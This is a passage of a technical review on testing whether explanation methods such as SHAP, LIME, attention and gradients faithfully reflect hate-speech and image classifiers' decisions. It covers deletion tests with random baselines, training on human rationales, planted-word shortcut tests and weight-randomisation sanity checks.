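Explanation X, which highlights "idiots", has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. Explanation Y, which highlights "Muslims", has a comprehensiveness of 0.60 and a sufficiency of 0.12. Y is better on both measures, so it is more faithful than X, even though it is less plausible. X ranked higher on overlap with human rationales when the annotators had marked only "idiots".

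### How large a drop is large?

A drop of 0.60 is hard to interpret without knowing how much the score drops when other words are deleted. Suppose that deleting "These", "let", "pray" or "here" lowers the score by 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.00 respectively. Deleting one of the six words at random then lowers it by 0.12 on average, mostly because the deleted word is "Muslims" one time in six. Y's drop of 0.60 is five times that average. X's drop of 0.04 is below it, so highlighting a word at random would do better on average than X.

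The random deletion has to remove as many words as the explanation highlights, because longer explanations score better on both measures. An explanation that highlighted the entire post would have a perfect sufficiency of 0 and usually a very high comprehensiveness, but it wouldn't show a moderator which words mattered. Comparing a method that marks three words with one that marks ten is therefore unfair unless each has its own random baseline.

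A comprehensiveness figure depends on the classifier as well as the explanation. If one classifier relies on a single word and another spreads its decision over 20, removing the best possible one-word explanation will lower the first classifier's score a lot and the second's only a little. This matters a great deal when researchers retrain a classifier and report that its explanations have improved, but not when a tester compares two explanations of the same classifier.

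### Deleting one word at a time

Attanasio and colleagues tested their English and Italian misogyny classifiers by erasing one token at a time. The English classifier flagged "Ann is in the kitchen" as misogynous with a probability of 0.53. Erasing "Ann" lowered the probability by 0.40, and erasing "kitchen" lowered it by 0.24. In this example, the deletions favour SHAP, which gave both words its highest attribution (0.27), over Integrated Gradients, which counted both as evidence against misogyny.

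In other sentences, the attributions matched the effect of erasing words less closely. An abusive tweet with a probability of 0.90 contained three vulgar words, and a reader would probably highlight all of them. Erasing the one that insults women lowered the probability by 0.13, but erasing either of the others changed it by less than 0.01. Sampling-and-Occlusion, a method that estimates a word's contribution by hiding it, still gave the three words similar attributions of 0.20, 0.26 and 0.29. In another tweet, BERT split a slur into two tokens. SHAP gave the first token an attribution of 0.52 and the second 0.28, but erasing the first changed the probability by only 0.002, while erasing the second changed it by 0.36.

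Attanasio and colleagues recommend SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion as faithful methods and advise against gradients and attention. Their examples broadly support this advice but lack a random baseline, and even the recommended methods were wrong about some words.

### Deleting several words from thousands of comments

Carvalho, Gonçalo Oliveira and Silva (2026), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Explanations for Hate Speech Classification in Portuguese*, ran a larger test with the baseline that Attanasio and colleagues lacked. They used HateBRXplain, which contains 7,000 Instagram comments in Portuguese, half of them offensive. Two annotators had marked the reasons in each offensive comment. Carvalho and colleagues trained a random forest and XGBoost, both of which combine many decision trees. They removed the words that SHAP or LIME ranked highest, ran the classifiers again and measured how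 far the F1 score fell.

They also removed words at random, either from the whole comment or only from the words that the annotators had not marked ("unimportant" words). The table gives their results for XGBoost, which had an F1 of 0.79 on the unaltered comments. Overlap is the average intersection over union of the selected words and the human rationales.

| Words removed | F1 after removal | Fall in points | Average words selected | Overlap with human rationales |
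|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP's choice | 0.42 | 37 | 4.2 | 0.12 |
| LIME's choice | 0.51 | 28 | 4.2 | 0.40 |
| Human rationales | 0.52 | 27 | 5.5 | – |
| Random words | 0.61 | 18 | 4.2 | 0.21 |
| "Unimportant" words | 0.64 | 15 | 3.8 | 0.09 |

Removing random words lowered the score by 18 points, partly because the comments average only 12 to 15 words, so deleting a few removes much of the text. Without this baseline, SHAP's 37-point drop would look about twice as impressive as it is.

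The table also shows that a method can score high on faithfulness but low on plausibility. The words SHAP highlighted had the largest effect on the classifier, but they overlapped with the human rationales less than random words did. If Carvalho and colleagues had ranked the methods by overlap, LIME would have come first.

The random forest result is harder to interpret. SHAP's words lowered its F1 by 39 points, the largest fall in the study, while random words lowered it by 19. But SHAP selected almost 12 words per comment on average, compared with about four for the random baseline. In a comment of 12 to 15 words, that leaves very little to classify. Carvalho and colleagues also counted any comment that had become empty as not offensive. If a classifier called everything inoffensive, its F1 averaged over the two classes would be 0.33, and SHAP's deletions brought the forest to 0.40. The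 result may reflect how much text went missing more than which words SHAP chose. (The word counts are averages for each method, and Carvalho and colleagues do not tie them to the particular settings that produced the F1 scores, so the XGBoost comparison may be less even than it looks too.)

SHAP and LIME also had more chances than the random baseline to produce a low score. Carvalho and colleagues report the setting that did the most damage for each method, and they could choose among three ways of selecting words for SHAP and LIME but only one for the random baseline.

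F1 is also an indirect measure. It compares the classifier's predictions with the original labels, whereas comprehensiveness compares the classifier's scores before and after the words are removed. Suppose a classifier flags a harmless holiday greeting because it contains "Muslims". If an explanation correctly identifies that word and the tester deletes it, the classifier would pass the greeting and F1 would rise, so the test would count the correct explanation as a failure. In moderation, false positives caused by identity terms are among the cases where people most want a faithful explanation, so the change in the classifier's score is the better measure.

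Carvalho and colleagues conclude that the words highlighted by SHAP and LIME are more faithful than those chosen by annotators or language models. But the annotators marked words only in the offensive comments, so removing those words could change only half of the data. The language models, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, classified the comments themselves and highlighted words to explain their own classifications. Removing those words lowered their performance by 20 to 23 points, but the study has no random baseline for these two models. Llama 3 also highlighted only two or three words per comment. The comparison with SHAP and LIME therefore involves different classifiers and different amounts of removed text.

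### SHAP against attention

The most consistent result in these tests is that SHAP does better than attention. In *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, Firmawan and Darnoto compared the two on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They trained each network once on film reviews and once on 24,783 tweets, of which 5.8% were hate speech. They then replaced the one, three or five highest-ranked tokens with a mask marker, which hides a word but keeps its place in the sentence. They measured the average change in the network's confidence on 200 texts from each collection.

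On the tweets, masking SHAP's top token changed the classifier's confidence by 12.6 to 18.1 percentage points, depending on the network, while masking attention's top token changed it by 7.9 to 10.2. Masking five tokens changed it by 30.2 to 39.8 points for SHAP and 19.7 to 25.1 for attention. SHAP's tokens had the larger effect in every comparison. The changes were smaller on tweets than on film reviews, and Firmawan and Darnoto suggest that in tweets the classifier relies on slang and context spread over many words.

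The ranking of SHAP over attention seems secure, but the size of the scores is harder to interpret because Firmawan and Darnoto did not mask random tokens for comparison. The tweets averaged 21 tokens, so masking five hides almost a quarter of the text. Their measure also ignores direction, so a token counts in an explanation's favour even if masking it makes the network more confident. If hate speech also made up 5.8% of the 200 tweets, only about 12 were hateful, and the scores would mostly reflect explanations of why the networks let tweets pass. The networks were between 85.1% and 91.3% accurate, below the roughly 94% that a program would score by flagging nothing.

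The deletion test also favors SHAP over attention weights, because SHAP itself masks words and measures how the score changes, while attention weights involve no masking. If a network scores masked text strangely, SHAP will attribute the strange scores to whichever words it masked, and the test will confirm the attribution. Agreement between SHAP and a deletion test is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

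### Does training on human rationales make explanations more faithful?

HateXplain's networks, which learned from annotators' marks as well as labels, showed that overlap with people and comprehensiveness can move separately. Later methods widen the gap. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* introduced Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), which trains BERT to minimise this sum:

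total loss = classification error + α × mean squared difference between attention and human marks

The attention in the formula comes from one attention head, a single set of weights in the eighth layer of the network. These weights also serve later as the explanation. When α is 0, the network learns only from the labels. The chosen value of 10 adds a heavy penalty for attending to other words.

Muscato and colleagues reran this method and an earlier one, Masked Rationale Prediction (MRP), using the same measurements for both. MRP first trains the network to predict hidden parts of the human rationale, then trains it on the labels. The table compares the attention-based explanations on HateXplain. The first row comes from the paper that introduced SRA.

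| BERT trained on | Accuracy | IoU-F1 | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.690 | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| Labels and rationales, HateXplain's method | 0.698 | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| Labels and rationales, MRP | 0.704 | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.479 | 0.067 |
| Labels and rationales, SRA | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

SRA raised IoU-F1, the overlap with whole spans that annotators marked, from 0.120 under HateXplain's method to 0.539. Comprehensiveness barely changed, going from 0.424 to 0.417, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of 0.019 across SRA's five training runs. Removing the highlighted words therefore affected the score no more than before, even though the explanations seemed much better judging by the highlights alone. Comprehensiveness was also slightly lower than for BERT trained on labels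 alone.

One plausible reason is that the penalty applies to only one of BERT-base's 144 attention heads. Training can shift that head's attention to the words that annotators marked while the other heads continue to classify the text much as before. Accuracy barely changed, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Sufficiency improved from 0.160 under HateXplain's method to −0.013 under SRA. The negative value means that the classifier was slightly more confident with the highlighted words alone than with the whole post. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* attributes this to the absence of distracting context. But sufficiency may also favour plausible words because the words annotators mark in a hateful post are often a short list of slurs and group names, and most hate-speech classifiers would probably flag such a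 list regardless of what produced the original score. So SRA's highlights are good evidence for the verdict, but the classifier may not have used them when it scored the whole post.

The Portuguese results support the same conclusion. On HateBRXplain, SRA's highlights matched human spans better than LIME's did on the same base network, with an IoU-F1 of 0.716 against 0.586. But their comprehensiveness was lower, at 0.454 against 0.909. The two networks were trained differently, so the gap can't be attributed to the explanation methods alone. It still casts doubt on the paper's suggestion that SRA's explanations are preferable because a post-hoc method may not reflect the model's actual decision process.

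#### A more favourable result

Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (*X-MuTeST*, 2026) trained two multilingual networks with and without human rationales in Telugu, Hindi and English. They explained each network with LIME and with their own method, which compares the classifier's output for the whole text with its output for single words, pairs and triples. Training with rationales improved both comprehensiveness and sufficiency in all 12 combinations of network, language and explanation method. For English hate speech, when LIME was used to explain XLM-R, comprehensiveness rose from 0.650 to 0.745 and sufficiency improved from 0.124 to 0.056.

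LIME is the same procedure before and after training, so the classifier must have changed. The networks trained on rationales may have based their decisions on fewer words, which would make any competent explanation score higher. That could help moderators, who can understand a decision based on four words more easily than one based on 20. But the higher score would then reflect a change in the classifier's decisions and would not show that LIME had become more accurate.

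The Telugu figures also need a baseline. Rehman and colleagues always masked the five highest-ranked tokens, and the Telugu comments averaged 6.46 words. Masking five of six or seven words leaves only one or two, so even a poor explanation would have high comprehensiveness. The English and Hindi results are more informative because those comments averaged about 19 words.

### Two versions of one measure

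To measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency, a tester must decide which words count as highlighted, but most explanation methods give each word a graded score. Muscato and colleagues call the usual versions "hard" and compare them with "soft" versions that use the scores directly. Each word has an importance score r between 0 and 1. For soft comprehensiveness, the tester multiplies the list of numbers that represents the word by 1 − r, so a word with a score of 0.8 has its numbers reduced to a fifth of their original values. For soft sufficiency, the tester multiplies by r, which reduces the same word's numbers to four-fifths.

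Muscato and colleagues were mainly interested in disagreement between annotators. Besides the usual practice of keeping only the words that a majority marked, they trained networks on the union of all the annotators' marks, on randomly sampled words and on soft rationales, which give each word a graded weight that reflects how the annotators differed. They paired the soft rationales with soft labels, such as 0.67 for hate and 0.33 for offensive. Networks trained on these softer representations generally did better on classification and plausibility. On faithfulness, they did better mainly on the soft measures, while networks trained on majority marks tended to do well on the hard ones.

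The choice of measure can decide which method scores best. Of the ten networks that Muscato and colleagues list for HateXplain, an MRP network trained on soft labels and rationales had the worst hard sufficiency (0.293, where lower is better) but the best soft sufficiency (0.092). SRA trained on majority marks scored better than its MRP counterpart on hard sufficiency (−0.013 against 0.067) but worse on soft sufficiency (0.283 against 0.145).

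Muscato and colleagues calculated how the measures correlate across their networks:

| Pair of measures | HateXplain | HateBRXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Hard and soft comprehensiveness | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Hard and soft sufficiency | −0.46 | −0.21 |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, both hard | −0.52 | −0.74 |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, both soft | −0.67 | −0.90 |

If the hard and soft versions measured the same property, their correlation should be close to 1. For comprehensiveness it was moderate in English and absent in Portuguese, and for sufficiency it was negative in both. Each correlation was computed from about ten networks, and with so few, it must reach about 0.63 in magnitude to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level. The data therefore don't show that the two versions of sufficiency really oppose each other, but a tester still has no grounds for substituting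 one version of either measure for the other.

In the other two rows, comprehensiveness and sufficiency broadly agree, both within the hard versions and within the soft versions. The correlation is negative, but high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both good, so networks that did well on one measure tended to do well on the other. Muscato and colleagues read the negative correlation as a trade-off, which makes the result sound less encouraging than it is.

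Muscato and colleagues advise choosing a measure to suit the purpose and checking the choice with experts in the field. For moderation, it seems sensible to base this choice on what the moderator sees. If her screen shows words as either highlighted or plain, the hard version tests the explanation she receives, and the tester should remove exactly the highlighted words. If the screen uses darker and lighter shading, the soft version is closer to what she sees. In either case, the team should fix the measure and the number of words before comparing methods. Otherwise it can find a measure that favours almost any of them.

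One result should make readers cautious about the rationale experiments as a whole. The SRA network trained on randomly sampled words had the highest IoU-F1 of all ten networks, at 0.557. Its sufficiency was −0.010, almost the same as when SRA learned from majority marks. Muscato and colleagues say only that the words were randomly sampled. The result is unremarkable if they sampled from words that annotators had marked, but if they sampled from the whole post, it is hard to see what the network learned from the rationales. Training on randomly sampled words did much worse in Portuguese, with an IoU-F1 of 0.373 against 0.716 for the majority marks.

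The study used only attention weights as explanations, and Muscato and colleagues acknowledge that attention may not reflect a model's reasoning. They plan to extend the comparison to Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP. They also showed 40 posts to five people and asked them to guess whether the prediction would change without the highlighted words, and the five often disagreed.

### Does the score fall because the post is broken?

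The main objection to deletion tests is that the classifier learned from whole posts, and nothing in its training ensures a sensible score for posts with words missing. Without "Muslims", the example reads "These idiots let pray here", which nobody would write. The score may fall to 0.30 because the reason for the flag is gone, or because the sentence no longer resembles the hateful posts in the training data. The objection applies even more strongly to sufficiency, which often reduces a post to one or two words.

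The sentence about Ann suggests that the worry is justified. When Attanasio and colleagues erased "is", the probability of misogyny rose by 0.15, and when they erased "the", it fell by 0.13. Neither word has anything to do with women, yet the fall for "the" was about as large as the fall for the slur in the abusive tweet. This comparison overstates the effect of "the" a little, because a probability near 0.5 moves more easily than one near 0.9. In log-odds, which correct for this, the slur had about twice the effect of "the". A drop of 0.13 therefore doesn't prove that a word was the reason for the classification.

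A random baseline answers part of the objection. Removing random words breaks sentences too, so if removing the highlighted words lowers the score far more, sentence damage alone can't explain the difference. But removing a noun leaves a different kind of gap from removing "the", and explanations of hate speech mostly highlight nouns and adjectives. A stricter baseline would remove random words of the same part of speech from similar positions.

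The objection is also weaker for some classifiers. The random forest and XGBoost models in the test by Carvalho and colleagues receive a list of word weights without word order, so a comment with a word removed has the same form as any other comment that lacks the word. Transformers such as BERT instead represent each word with numbers that depend on the surrounding words. Masking keeps the other words in place, and BERT's general language training already includes the mask marker, because it involves predicting hidden words. But training to recognise hate speech does not normally include masked posts, so the classification of such a post is still somewhat unreliable.

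#### Retraining after the removal

Remove and retrain (ROAR) addresses the problem of unfamiliar gaps by training a new classifier on posts that already have words missing. The tester removes the highest-ranked words from every post in the training and test data, trains a classifier on what is left, and measures its accuracy. She then does the same after removing random words instead. If accuracy falls further without the highest-ranked words than without random ones, the highest-ranked words carried information about the labels.

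Retraining produces a different classifier from the one the deletion test was meant to examine. Suppose that "Muslims" drove the original score and the training data also contain many insults. Once the group names are removed, the new classifier can learn to rely on "idiots" and may be just as accurate. "Muslims" would then seem unimportant, although the original classifier depended on it. Retraining therefore measures what the data contain rather than what the original classifier uses.

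A recursive version of the procedure partly solves this problem. The tester removes only a few words, retrains the classifier, generates new explanations, and removes the words they highlight. If the classifier now relies on "idiots" instead of "Muslims", "idiots" will be highlighted in the next round, and accuracy should fall once both words are gone. This takes a lot of computation, since ten rounds with five training runs each come to 50 runs for every explanation method. The gaps can also reveal the label, because an explanation method may remove different kinds of words from hateful posts and harmless ones, and the new classifier can learn the difference. And the result is an average over a whole dataset, so a moderator can't use it to judge whether the explanation on her screen is faithful.

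#### Filling the gap with another word

The tester can instead keep the same classifier and fill the gap in the sentence. A language model proposes words that fit, giving sentences such as "These idiots let children pray here" and "These idiots let tourists pray here", and the tester averages the classifier's scores for them. The classifier then receives sentences that people might write.

Attanasio and colleagues replaced "Ann" with "David" by hand, which kept the sentence intact, and the probability of misogyny fell from 0.53 to 0.14. Erasing "Ann" had lowered it to 0.13, nearly the same value, so damage to the sentence was probably not the main cause of that drop. It would be useful to know how often replacement and erasure agree over thousands of posts.

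However, replacement words bring their own meaning. If the language model replaces "Muslims" with "Jews" or "Hindus", a classifier that reacts to any religious group will still return a high score, and the word "Muslims" will seem not to affect it. If the replacement is "children", the score may fall sharply. Both results are correct, but the first compares Muslims with other religious groups and the second compares Muslims with children. The tester has to decide which comparison she wants. If she accepts the language model's most likely suggestions, they will tend to determine the comparison instead.

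#### Training the classifier to expect gaps

The developer can also prepare the classifier in advance by masking a random share of the words in some of the labelled training posts, so that masked posts become ordinary input. The developer can then run a deletion test on the same network that makes the decisions, without retraining it or inventing replacement words. This seems the most satisfactory solution for a team that trains its own classifier.

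Training on posts with masked words doesn't help an outsider who wants to test an existing classifier, and it also changes what the classifier learns. A post that was hateful because of one slur keeps its label when the slur is masked. Training on such posts teaches the network to flag text whose visible part is harmless, perhaps because of the group it mentions. Before relying on the cleaner tests, the team would need to confirm that masking hadn't made the network's errors worse.

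### What a large drop leaves open

An explanation passes this test if removing the highlighted words lowers the score much more than removing random words of the same kind, and if replacing them with fluent alternatives gives similar results. Passing shows that the words matter to this score, but not how they matter. If more than one word is highlighted, the drops from removing each word on its own can be misleading.

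The measures behave oddly when words can stand in for each other. Consider two invented classifiers that both give the example post 0.90. One needs an insult or a group name, and the other needs both:

| Classifier | Score without either one of the words | Score with only one of them | Comprehensiveness of X and of Y | Sufficiency of X and of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs "idiots" or "Muslims" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
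| Needs "idiots" and "Muslims" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

For the classifier that needs only one of the words, X and Y each have perfect sufficiency and the worst comprehensiveness. The scores are reversed for the classifier that needs both. A tester who used only comprehensiveness would conclude that neither word mattered to the first classifier and that each was almost the whole reason for the second one's score. Reporting both measures makes this pattern visible, which is a good argument for never relying on only one.

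Attanasio and colleagues found a real case in Italian. Their classifier gave a sentence that objectified a woman a probability of misogyny of only 0.03, apparently because it opened with a vulgar two-word exclamation that Italians use without referring to women. Erasing the first word of the exclamation raised the probability by 0.95, and erasing the second raised it by 0.80. These changes add up to 1.75, but a probability can change by at most 1. Once the first word was gone, erasing the second changed the probability by just 0.01. The score was low only when both words were present, but SHAP gave −0.69 to the first word and −0.01 to the second, as though the first word alone had lowered the score.

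A tester can look for such combinations by deleting two words together and comparing the change in score with the sum of the separate changes. In the running example, the separate drops are 0.04 for "idiots" and 0.60 for "Muslims". If the score without both words were 0.10, the joint drop would be 0.80, which is 0.16 more than the sum. This would mean that when only one of the words is deleted, the other partly keeps the score up, so explanation X would deserve a little more credit than the 0.04 drop suggests. Testing two words this way is easy, but testing a whole post is not, since 20 words form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

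Even when deleting a single word lowers the score, the drop can have several explanations. The classifier may respond to any mention of Muslims, to mentions of Muslims only when an insult is nearby, or to any religious group in a sentence about what people are allowed to do. Deleting "Muslims" could lower the score by the same 0.60 in all three cases, but a developer would need different training data to correct each one.

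## Does the method find the reason when the reason is known?

In a deletion test, the classifier's true reason is unknown, so the tester still has to argue about how much of a drop in the score came from the missing word and how much from the gap it left. Researchers can avoid this argument by giving the classifier a known reason. They add to the training data an artificial word that determines the label, train a network until it relies on that word, and count how often an explanation method ranks the word first.

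### Planting a word in hate-speech data

Suppose a team has 10,000 labelled posts, half of them hateful, and picks two nonsense words, "zorb" and "flim", that don't appear in the data. It copies 2,000 random posts. It inserts "zorb" at a random place in half of the copies and labels them hateful, whatever they say. It inserts "flim" in the other half and labels them harmless. "The library zorb opens at nine" therefore counts as hateful, and "These idiots flim let Muslims pray here" counts as harmless.

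The team then trains two classifiers of the same design, one on all 12,000 posts and one on the original 10,000, and tests both on 1,000 new posts that each contain a planted word. If the first classifier gets 998 right and the second only about 500, the first has learned the rule, because the second's score shows that the rest of the text doesn't predict the label. This evidence comes from the classifiers' behaviour, not from any explanation method.

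The team runs the explanation software only after that. For "The library zorb opens at nine", a faithful method should rank "zorb" first. A method that ranks "library" first is wrong, and nobody has to judge whether "library" is a sensible reason. The result is harder to judge for "These idiots zorb let Muslims pray here", which is hateful under the planted rule but would probably be flagged without it, so ranking "Muslims" first might be justified. The clearest test posts are those in which the planted word reverses the original label.

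### How far the best method depends on the network

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran this test in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* on three collections of text. One is close to moderation and contains Wikipedia comments, 9% of them labelled toxic. The others contain single sentences from film reviews (SST2) and whole film reviews (IMDB), which are about ten times as long as the single sentences. They trained BERT and an LSTM, from the same older family of networks as HateXplain's BiRNN.

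The researchers planted three kinds of rule. In the simplest, one token decides the label. In the second, that token decides the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens decides the label. The two-token rules imitate real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" alone means little. They also scattered single planted tokens through ordinary training texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone could not predict the label under the two-token rules.

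The networks learned the planted rules almost perfectly. Across all the planted test sets, the lowest accuracy was 99.7% for BERT and 99.8% for the LSTM, while networks trained on the original data scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the networks learned the planted rule in addition to whatever else they had learned.

Bastings and colleagues score an explanation in two ways, where k is the number of planted tokens in the rule:

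precision = planted tokens among the explanation's top k / k

rank = position of the lowest-ranked planted token

Precision and rank are both averaged over the test texts. Suppose the rule needs "zorb" and "kip" together, and a method ranks the words of a post as "zorb", "nine", "library", "kip". For this post, the method's precision is 1/2 and its rank is 4, so a reader would have to go through four words to see the whole rule.

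The table gives the precision on the Wikipedia comments.

| Explanation method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, average | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
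| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

Every method did better than random ranking, which scored between 0.03 and 0.07 on the LSTM's comments. But the best method for one network was among the worst for the other. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline found nearly every planted token in the LSTM but fewer than half in BERT, while the length of the gradient worked well on BERT and poorly on the LSTM.

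The first two rows start from the same calculation. For each token, the gradient has one value for every number that represents it (768 in this version of BERT), and the software has to combine these values into a single score. It can average them, in which case positive and negative values cancel out, or it can take the length of the list, known as the L2 norm:

length = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g₇₆₈²)

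On BERT, this choice alone changed the precision from 0.41 to 0.99 for the simplest rule. Bastings and colleagues think it also explains why another team, which averaged, found single planted words in film reviews only 12 or 13% of the time. So if a platform reports only that it "used gradients", readers learn very little about how good its explanations are.

Other settings also mattered. Replacing the zero baseline for Integrated Gradients with BERT's mask marker raised precision on the one-token rule from 0.41 to 0.69, but using 1,000 steps along the path instead of 100 made hardly any difference. LIME found BERT's single token 67% of the time with 100 altered copies of each comment and 98% with 1,000. It did better when it replaced words with a marker for unknown words than when it erased them, probably because that marker had appeared in the networks' training data.

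LIME's results on BERT also show that a simple test can make a method look better than it is. LIME was perfect on one-token rules. When the label depended on a token in context, its precision fell to 0.59 and the lower-ranked of the two tokens came 77th on average, so a moderator looking at the top few words would have seen at most half of the rule.

Some of the low scores on two-token rules may be unfair. When a planted rule needs both tokens, Integrated Gradients can defensibly give all the credit to one of them, but the test would count the other as missed. This objection doesn't apply to its score on single-token rules, where only one token should get credit.

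The gradient's length did surprisingly well, given that Attanasio and colleagues advised against gradients after examining their misogyny classifiers. The test doesn't easily explain this success, because the gradient's length involves no masking and so lacks SHAP's advantage in a deletion test. A practical drawback is that a length is never negative, so the highlighting can't distinguish a word that raised the score from one that lowered it. In "I do not hate anyone", a moderator might see "not" in the darkest shade and think it was part of the offence.

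Bastings and colleagues trained and explained each network once, so small differences in the table may not be repeatable. They tested neither SHAP nor attention. The gap between BERT and the LSTM is also a reason not to assume that the ranking holds for larger language models, and the researchers warn that results may differ for models of another size or depth.

### Taking the reason away

The opposite experiment removes everything the classifier has learned by replacing the network's weights with random numbers. The tester then runs the explanation method again on the same post. The network's new score is meaningless. If the method still highlights "idiots", the highlight can't have come from anything the network learned, and it would have appeared whether or not the original classifier relied on the word.

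In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps for image classifiers. In their main experiment, they randomised Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects, in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output. After each stage, they compared the new heatmap with the original.

Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps barely changed, even when no trained layer was left. This method calculates a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives crisp outlines. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those outlines by a Grad-CAM map, barely changed either. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Adebayo and colleagues compare the failed methods to an edge detector, a program that traces sharp transitions in a picture without using any classifier. On a nudity classifier, such a heatmap could outline a body convincingly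 without helping a reviewer understand why the classifier flagged the picture.

With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, but the ranking of the pixels, with positive and negative values kept apart, lost all correlation with the original almost immediately. The formula multiplies the gradient by the difference between the picture and the baseline, so the outline can appear whatever the gradient is. Someone who checked only by eye would have thought that randomisation had barely changed the explanation.

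In a second version of the test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on them. Such a network can only memorise the labels, because shuffling removes their relation to the pictures. On handwritten digits, plain gradients differed substantially from those of a normally trained network, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant.

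#### What the critics found

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A trained network should respond to it, and a random network may do so too, so two similar heatmaps could both be right. They designed tasks with a clearer answer. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the objects, here the espresso, determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso when the network was trained, but highlighted both objects when it was untrained.

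Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the test on these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld show this with example heatmaps and don't give an error rate, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the network. They conclude that the test, carried out properly, may be too easy to separate good methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring. Researchers often measure how much a heatmap has changed with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which includes this factor for two maps A and B:

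(2 × covariance of A and B + c) / (variance of A + variance of B + c)

Here c is a small constant. Two maps of random noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A program that coloured pixels at random, without using the classifier, would get nearly the best possible score. Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps explain why they score so well.

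Binder and colleagues also show that a faithful explanation should sometimes change little when layers are randomised. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and if the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the upper layers can't either. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised single layers of one such network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. Because the network had hardly changed, a completely different heatmap would have misrepresented it.

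Binder and colleagues ran a deletion test on images, replacing the highest-rated patches with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, which reverses the ranking from the randomisation test. Using blurred patches also has problems, as they acknowledge, so this doesn't establish which ranking is right.

They accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the explanation at all, but not as a way to rank methods that pass. They suggest comparing only the parts of the picture that the lower layers respond to, or leaving out whatever passes through the skip connections. Each refinement has to suit a particular network design, so the test loses the simplicity that made it attractive.

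The yes-or-no reading of the test seems right. If a method returns the same map for a trained and an untrained network on a task where the two ought to differ, it should be discarded. If the map changes, we know only that it depends on the weights in some way. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) nevertheless uses the test as positive evidence. It applies the test to an image classifier, finds little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Binder's random pixels would also show little similarity, so they would support the same conclusion.

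#### The same test on text

Most of this work is about images, and the results don't carry over directly to posts. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomised a BERT classifier of film-review sentences layer by layer and recalculated Integrated Gradients each time. The typical similarity between the new and the original explanations was close to zero. The formula leaves a picture's shapes visible in the explanation, but the numbers that represent a word have no such visible structure. The software also adds up the attribution values for those numbers to give one score per word, and positive and negative values largely cancel out.

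Integrated Gradients passes the randomisation test on BERT, yet with the baseline of zeros it missed more than half of the planted tokens in BERT's toxicity classifier. The two experiments used different data, but they show that a method can pass the test, because its explanations depend heavily on the network's weights, and still fail to identify the word that decided the label.

### When nobody suspects the shortcut

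In a planted test, the tester knows which word to look for, but a moderator who opens a flagged post or an auditor who samples a few hundred doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the problem of not knowing what to look for, using image classifiers that estimated age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or named dog breeds.

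The researchers planted a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. To confirm that a network had learned to use the planted feature as a shortcut, they took images that it did not assign to that class, added the feature, and measured the share that it then assigned to the class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if this share exceeded 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for every planted feature and class.

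When the researchers knew about a tag or a stripe and examined images that contained it, the heatmaps highlighted it. The methods worked poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there, because a blur has no edge to highlight. Some features of posts, such as length and dialect, present a similar problem. If a classifier reacts to one of these, highlighted words would be a poor way to show it, because the reaction doesn't come from any single word.

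The heatmaps also highlighted tags that the network did not use. The table gives the SSIM between each method's heatmaps of tagged images and an ideal map that marks only the tag. As a rule of thumb, the researchers treat scores from 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate visual similarity and scores above 0.75 as high.

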